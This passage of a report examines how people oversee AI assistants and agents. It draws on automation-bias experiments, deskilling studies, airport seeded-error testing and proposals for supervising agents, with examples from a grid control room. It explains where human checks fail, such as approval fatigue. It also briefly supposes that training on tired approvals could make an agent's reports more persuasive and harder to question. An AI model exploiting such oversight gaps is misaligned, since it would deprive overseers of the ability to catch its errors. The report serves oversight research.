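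The aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong for half of the students, while the others received only correct diagnoses until the end. After either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, both groups received a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed it.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | Had seen an early wrong diagnosis | Had not seen one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
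| 20 (about two hours) | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Total | 2 of 44 (5%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |

The overall difference is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 29 percentage points. The early failure also led students to check more. In the two-hour sessions, those who had seen it looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this gap did not close over time. They did not take significantly longer to decide.

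It is less certain that the protection against errors lasted. Nearly all of the difference in errors comes from the half-hour sessions. After two hours, two students in one group and three in the other followed the wrong diagnosis. The researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, and with so few errors the pattern may be chance. Still, the experiment shows that the extra checking lasted for two hours, but it doesn't show that the reduction in errors did.

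Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure still made the error, so an early failure may reduce automation bias without preventing it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, and these results conflict with that conclusion less than they seem to.

### Looking without seeing

In another experiment in the same article, 42 students worked with an aid, and 18 of them followed its first wrong diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 did so even though they had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

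The log files show that students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace. In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked what the readings had shown. Of the five students who had opened all the necessary readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis, four could not report them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low.

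Operators who are rewarded in training for opening the right screens may learn to open them without thinking about what is on them. A rise in logged checks is therefore weaker evidence that practice works than a rise in errors caught.

### Does practice cost justified trust?

A single early failure sharply reduced students' trust in the aid. Their ratings recovered slowly as the aid went on to make correct diagnoses, but stayed below those of students who had seen no failure. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people can give too much weight to experiences that stand out, and a dramatic failure in training could be one of these.

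Lower trust may be harmless if it only makes people check more. The Berlin experiments are somewhat encouraging because failures in one function didn't change how people used the other. Operators can apparently become wary of an assistant's diagnoses without becoming wary of its alarms. But the researchers measured trust and checking, not how often people rejected correct diagnoses, so we don't know how much under-reliance the failures caused.

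A small increase in under-reliance would cancel out the benefit. If practice raised the catch rate in the earlier invented example by 16 percentage points, as the early failure did, the operator would accept about eight fewer of the 50 wrong proposals. This would prevent about 80 units of harm, at ten units per proposal. Rejecting 80 more right proposals would do the same amount of harm, so practice would be worthwhile only if it raised the false-rejection rate by less than about 8 percentage points. The short lesson for Estonian students raised that rate by about 18 points. If only five of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, the limit would be less than one percentage point.

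### Learning where a particular model is weak

Practice with a system that fails mainly teaches operators that the system can be wrong, while onboarding with worked cases tries to teach them when it is likely to be wrong. The trainee judges a case with the AI's help, then learns the right answer, and gradually works out which kinds of case the AI handles badly.

The choice of cases matters because a trainee can work through only a few. *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) presents a way to choose cases that each represent many similar ones. Crowd workers answered questions with an AI's help and wrote their own guidelines for when to rely on it. Workers who drew the right lessons from the cases improved, so feedback alone was not enough for everyone.

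*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method that teaches the lesson as explicit rules. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group in words to produce the rules. The researchers tested the method on object detection and question answering, and report that it can make human-AI teams more accurate.

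For a grid operator, such a rule might be that the assistant underestimates the load on northern lines when wind speeds change quickly. The operator then knows which proposals to doubt. Training can also protect justified trust if it includes cases in which people tend to overrule the assistant wrongly. But a rule about wind doesn't help the operator catch errors caused by a faulty sensor, and no rule can cover weaknesses the developer hasn't found. Tests with crowd workers can't show whether operators would remember the rules after months on the job.

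It is harder to teach people about language models in this way. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, the models' versatility can hide where they are weak, and a rule learned from one type of question might not hold for another. The workshop for French pupils included something like worked cases, but combined them with an explanation of how the models work, so the study can't show how much the practice contributed.

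### A practice session for the grid operator

A trainer could build on these findings with a session of about two hours in a control-room simulator. The operator would handle overloads with the assistant while answering calls from field crews. In one case, the assistant would propose sending power through a line that is due for maintenance in 20 minutes. In another, the load on a line would slowly rise to 103% of its limit and the assistant would give no alert.

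None of the experiments involved grid operators, so applying their results to a control room is an inference. The evidence supports some parts of the session more directly than others.

| Part of the session | Basis |
|---|---|
| Include both wrong proposals and missed overloads | Finding: practising one kind of failure did not help with the other |
| Tell operators about every failure they overlooked | Partly inference: successful practice included such feedback, but no experiment compared it with practice without feedback |
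| Have operators solve overloads without the assistant first | Inference: the Berlin participants all did this, so its effect is unknown |
| Space the failures irregularly, with some quiet stretches | Inference from the flight simulation, which varied a system's accuracy during work, not training |
| Pause after some decisions and ask what the readings showed | Inference: the researchers used this to explain errors, not to prevent them |
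| Include difficult but correct proposals, and count how many the operator rejects | Inference: meant to protect justified trust |
| Tell operators how often the real assistant errs | Inference: meant to correct the impression that it fails as often as in training |
| Repeat the session | Inference: no experiment shows how often this is necessary |

Trainers face a trade-off in choosing how often the practice system fails. Two failures in ten cases, as in the experiment on missed alarms, give operators plenty to learn from in an afternoon. But if the real assistant errs once in 200 proposals, they will soon notice that it is much better than the practice system. They may then decide the training was unrealistic and check less. Telling them the true rate is honest, but they will then know that most checks will find nothing.

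### When an update makes the lesson obsolete

A model update can remove the weaknesses that operators practised on and introduce others. Suppose an assistant makes 50 errors in 1,000 proposals, 30 of them during storms. Operators learn this in training, so they check every proposal made in a storm, catch all 30 of those errors, and accept the other 20. The developer then releases a better model that makes 30 errors in 1,000 proposals, 3 of them during storms. Operators who keep their old habits now catch 3 errors and accept 27, seven more than before, even though the new model makes fewer errors overall.

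More specific training goes out of date faster. A rule about wind speeds may be wrong after one model update, whereas the habit of watching the lines when no alarm is active remains useful with any version. Trainers could therefore keep the general exercises and replace the cases that depend on a particular model. They could run the old cases through the new model to see which of the practised errors it still makes. Operators would need to know which weaknesses have gone and which are new.

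Finding the new weaknesses takes longer as models improve. To collect 20 real errors for a practice session, a developer has to examine about 400 proposals if one in 20 is wrong, but about 4,000 if one in 200 is wrong. If the developer releases updates faster than it can collect and check these cases, operators will always practise on the errors of an earlier model.

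## What happens to skill and vigilance over months of use?

Operators can become worse at catching errors even when the assistant doesn't change. They may lose the skill to do the task without it, or keep the skill but stop checking its proposals. After four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before, though other changes at the clinics may explain the drop. There is less evidence about checking, and the case for most remedies is based on inference. The most relevant data come from airport security, because many airports regularly test their staff with images of fictional weapons.

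A loss of vigilance and a loss of skill can lower an operator's catch rate by the same amount. Suppose an operator checks 90% of wrong proposals and recognises the error in 90% of those checks, for a catch rate of 81%. The catch rate falls to 45% if the operator starts checking only half of the wrong proposals, or checks as often as before but recognises only half of the errors. An employer can find out which has happened by giving the operator similar cases and saying that some contain errors. An operator who finds them still has the skill and needs more time or more reason to check, while one who can't find them needs practice.

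### Loss of skill

Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality. In late 2021, four clinics installed a system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the installation and the three months after.

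The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A clinic that compared only its AI days with its other days would therefore have seen an improvement of about three points and missed that both rates were below the earlier 28.4%.

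All four clinics received the AI, so the researchers had no similar clinic without it for comparison. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel or why more than a third of the patients had come. Detection fell furthest at the two clinics where it had been highest. This could partly be chance, because an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

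In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites contrary evidence from a study by Okumura and colleagues, which it calls a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, which is a loss of attention rather than skill. They also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. They say this to dismiss other gradual changes as an explanation, but it also makes rapid deskilling less likely.

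People who are still learning may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a software library that was new to all of them. All then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill that someone checking an AI's work needs most. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

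The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used it. The 12 people who let it write or debug most of their code averaged less than 40%. Another 12 asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts, and averaged 65% or more. But people chose their own way of using the assistant, so the second group may have scored higher because they were more interested in learning.

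The experiment lasted about an hour and measured how well people learned something new, so it can't show how quickly an expert forgets. It does suggest that a grid company should worry about trainees who have always had an assistant. Bainbridge expected automation to weaken the skills of experienced operators, but these trainees may never learn to find a remedy for an overload themselves.

### Loss of the habit of checking

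The form of an AI's help may also lead people to check it less. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared a chatbot that gave instructions for a task, one that gave the answer, and one that gave both. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises research on this question, which found that people came to rely more on formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers. This reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors when the system later gave incorrect guidance.

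A likely reason is that someone following instructions still has to do the task and may notice when a step doesn't work, while someone given an answer can accept it without looking at the problem. A grid assistant that names a breaker to open gives a direct answer. One that lists the three lines with spare capacity and lets the operator choose is closer to giving instructions, but it would take longer to use while a line heats up. Spatola's finding is about the format of a chatbot's help and does not show how much an operator still checks after six months at work.

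Spatola also blames the workplace. Time pressure, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it reasonable for staff to rely on the system, especially when they expect questioning it to bring more trouble than benefit. If so, the habit of checking may fade even among people who understand automation bias.

Attention also fades within a single shift. According to a 2018 newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss airport security research centre, people who watch for rare targets often get worse at it within 30 minutes, or within five to ten minutes if the task is very demanding. In one study of airport screeners at work, performance declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. A break may restore a tired operator's attention, but it won't change the expectation, built up over months, that the next proposal will be fine.

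### Seeded errors in live work

Airports test this kind of attention by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray scans, which the EDPS gives as an example of seeded errors. This practice, called threat image projection, usually affects 1% to 4% of bags. As Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional, and the system also reports any fictional threat the screener missed. The principle is older than airport screening, and *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

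Besides measuring performance, projection is meant to keep screeners alert. People are more likely to miss a target that rarely appears, and the fictional weapons make targets more common. They also provide feedback, which screeners would otherwise almost never get because real bombs are rare.

There is good evidence that threat image projection works as a measure. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected images also caught more real items. The average catch rate in the covert tests was 79%. For a screener with that rate, a projection score one standard deviation higher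 would correspond to a catch rate of about 85%.

However, a reliable score requires many images. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability rather than chance. With about 100 images per screener, the researchers found a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year. Later years required more images because most screeners had high scores by then, which made them harder to tell apart.

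It is less clear whether projection makes screeners better. Catch rates rose over the four years, but the airport replaced as little as 10% of the images a year, so staff may have learned to recognise them. The study also had no comparison group working without projection. Screeners caught a larger share of projected images than of real items, so some images were probably too easy. In an earlier study, screeners thought that about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. An employer who seeds errors into an AI assistant's proposals could reduce this problem by reusing real mistakes the assistant has made.

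A control room would have far fewer opportunities than an airport to test its staff. The screeners saw an average of 345 projected images each half-year, which at the airport's rate of 2.9% means that each inspected about 12,000 bags. Suppose a grid operator judges 1,000 proposals in the same period and the company adds errors at a rate of 3%. The operator would see only 30 added errors. If operators differed as much as the screeners did, the reliability of their scores would be about 0.4, so more than half of the differences between them would be due to chance. The company shouldn't use such scores to judge individuals. But with 20 operators it would have 600 results, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about four percentage points.

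Seeding errors on a power grid is also more dangerous than showing someone a fictional bomb, because a wrong switching action could cause a blackout. The software would have to block any seeded proposal that the operator accepts, then show the assistant's real proposal in time for the operator to judge it. A company could restrict seeding to mild overloads with plenty of time to decide, but it would then learn little about how operators behave under pressure. Testing for omission errors is harder still because the company would have to hide a real warning, so those tests belong in a simulator.

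Airports have also found that when screeners learn from the system that a suspicious object is not a projected image, they may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Similarly, a grid operator who doubts a proposal and learns that it is not a planted error might accept it. The company could avoid this by giving feedback only after the operator has finished with the case.

The projection system at this airport also did not show how often screeners raised false alarms. A company that plants errors in an assistant's proposals could measure false rejections too, by adding past proposals it knows to be sound.

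*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that operators who miss a planted error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. It also proposes watching for warning signs, such as faster reviews with no change in the approval rate. But it acknowledges that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to assess staff, and that people may adapt to whatever the employer measures. A falling rejection rate may also just mean that the AI has improved, and planted errors can help to check whether this is the reason.

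### Practice, workload and authority

An employer can try to preserve skill by scheduling work without the AI, in line with the French defence ethics committee's recommendation on basic skills. The colonoscopy study gives reason to doubt that this is enough. After AI was introduced, the doctors still performed 47% of the examinations in the analysis without it, yet their detection rate without AI was lower than before. If AI caused the drop, working without AI almost half the time did not prevent it. One possible explanation is that nobody told the doctors which growths they had missed. Unaided practice may work better if someone reviews the results, as a trainer could do after a simulated overload.

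Some staff may also use the AI when they are not supposed to. In the first pilot study for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were meant to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning. A control room can switch its assistant off, but an employer can't be sure that staff who have a chatbot on their phones are working without it.

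Another option is for the AI to give experts counterarguments and alternative interpretations instead of advice. The expert would then practise solving the problem every time. Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler recommend this in *Up-skilling human expertise with AI*, a poster from the AI4REALNET project. Their recommendation is based on five interviews about a dispatching scenario, so it still needs testing.

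Evidence from airport security gives some support to recurrent training. Schwaninger and Wales report that screeners became better at finding threats after a year of computer-based training that adjusts its difficulty as people improve. But the screeners learned to recognise objects in X-ray images, so the result may not apply to grid operators, who face a new combination of loads and outages each time. It is also unclear how often operators would need to train. The longest sessions in the Berlin experiments on failure practice tested its effect for about two hours, while US rules require nuclear reactor operators to take a test every year. An employer could find a suitable interval by testing some operators after three months and others after six or twelve, before any of them repeats the training.

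Employers can also limit how long operators do the task at a stretch. The EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a doctoral thesis. According to the thesis, researchers know little about how performance changes over time, so there is little evidence for the exact figure. Many airports would find longer sessions more practical.

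A time limit does not restrict how many decisions an operator must make. If checking a proposal takes four minutes and an operator can spend half of each hour on checks, they can check seven proposals an hour. If the assistant makes 20 an hour, the employer has to add staff, reduce the number of proposals or accept that most will go unchecked. This calculation needs a realistic figure for how long a check takes, which a company can measure in a simulator.

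None of this helps if operators who find an error don't dare to reject the proposal. Spatola wants operators to be able to use their formal right to override an AI in practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approvals and that employers remove targets for the volume of work. The evidence for such measures comes mostly from cases where they were missing, such as the Polish job centres whose managers discouraged staff from changing an algorithm's classifications. Employers can at least count how often supervisors overrule an operator who has rejected a proposal.

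### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching files, running software and sending messages, and may ask a person for permission along the way. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. Supervisors lose skill and awareness of the situation, as Bainbridge warned, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. Frequent requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

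People then look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed automatic tests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves only the overall plan can't catch an error in the details of a command. For example, a grid operator might rightly approve a plan to move power to another line and never see that the agent's command names the wrong breaker.

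Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training may make the agent's reports more confident and easier to skim, and so harder to question. The risk is plausible, but they do not measure it in a working system.

Their remedies require changes to both the interface and the organisation. The table groups some of them by the difficulty they could address.

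| Difficulty | What the interface could provide | What the organisation could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests for approval | Clear limits within which the agent may act without asking; related actions grouped for a single review; automatic checks where no judgement is necessary | Several people sharing long or high-stakes tasks |
| Approval without thought | A prompt to record one's own view first; questions such as which assumption the approval depends on | Breaks, rotation between tasks, planted errors |
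| Loss of expertise | The option to work without the agent's output | Regular work without AI, and retraining |
| Pressure to approve | Several options instead of one recommendation | Reviewers who gain nothing from approval, and rewards for careful review |

Mitchell and colleagues took most of these ideas from earlier research on people and automation, and added a few of their own. They did not test the ideas on people who supervise agents. Some of the ideas have had mixed results elsewhere. For example, the doctors and vets who judged cases before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall.

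*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise accepts that people can't approve every action. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is. Suppose a supervisor has one hour a day to review an agent's work. If the agent asks for approval 120 times, each request gets 30 seconds. If it asks only before the six irreversible actions, each gets ten minutes. The other 114 actions take effect without approval, so the supervisor needs a way to undo their effects. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says a supervisor must be able to do this, pause the agent and withdraw its access to other systems.

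The Singapore document also proposes relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This would save operators' attention for the most important decisions, but a record consisting mainly of approvals by people who had stopped reading is little evidence of reliability. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want independent checks of approvals, including comparisons between an agent's summary of its work and the raw log.

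They answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. This difference makes supervising an agent harder, but people may still be able to learn it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that using these tools takes attention, which long sessions with an agent wear down. Experiments on explanations have had mixed results, which supports their doubts.

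### Can vigilance be a safeguard?

Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) argue in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* that an organisation should not depend on vigilance. People watch a reliable system less closely, and they judge how far to trust it partly by how it behaves. Vigilance therefore depends on conditions that weaken it. Lehle and Kaesmayr conclude that training, better interfaces and more reliable AI cannot fix this.

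One proposal is to give people fixed authority over certain steps in a procedure, called Non-Delegable Junctures. People must carry out these steps because people set the standards for doing them well. An example is qualitative content analysis, a research method for sorting passages of text into categories. People decide which concepts are relevant, make the final decision on each category, and discuss the finished set with others who know the subject. An AI agent then applies the categories to the texts, but the software prevents it from starting until someone has documented the discussion. The discussion therefore takes place even if the researcher is tired or trusts the AI completely.

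A grid company could do something similar by having its engineers decide in advance which limits the assistant's proposals must stay within and which customers may lose power in an emergency. The software would then reject any proposal that broke these rules, however busy the operator was.

But software that forces people to make a decision can't make them think about it. In Lehle and Kaesmayr's example, an AI may suggest categories for the researcher to accept, modify or reject, just as an operator does with an AI proposal. A researcher who has accepted 200 sensible suggestions may not read the next one carefully. Lehle and Kaesmayr did not test their design, and they present it as a complement to monitoring, so they still expect some vigilance.

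Regulators who require recurrent training and limit working time act on the opposite view, that vigilance can remain good enough with continued support. Airport screening provides some evidence for this. In the study by Buser and colleagues, screeners caught 79% of the real items in covert tests, although genuine threats are extremely rare. They rotated between positions about every 20 minutes, received feedback on projected images and knew that the airport was monitoring them. This shows that people with such support can keep catching rare threats over years of work, but not how much the support contributed. In the experiments on failure practice, an early failure reduced later errors, which is evidence that training can help, though only over a few hours.

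A third possibility is that organisations can maintain vigilance, but at a rising cost. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an article from the US business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, argues that motivating people to stay alert costs more as an AI makes fewer errors. It recommends rewarding oversight and using systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. An assistant whose errors mostly occur during storms would be easier to supervise than one with the same number of errors spread evenly over the year.

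The level of vigilance operators need depends on the harm a missed error can do. Suppose a grid assistant makes 10,000 proposals a year, 50 of them wrong, and operators catch 79% of those, the same share as the airport screeners. They would accept ten or eleven wrong proposals a year. The company could tolerate that if each one only made electricity slightly more expensive for an hour, but not if any of them could cause a blackout. Even a 95% catch rate would let two or three through. Where an error could cause a blackout, the company therefore needs a fixed barrier, such as software that blocks any action that would overload another line. It would still need attentive operators to catch errors that no rule anticipates, such as a dangerous action that looks safe because a sensor is faulty.
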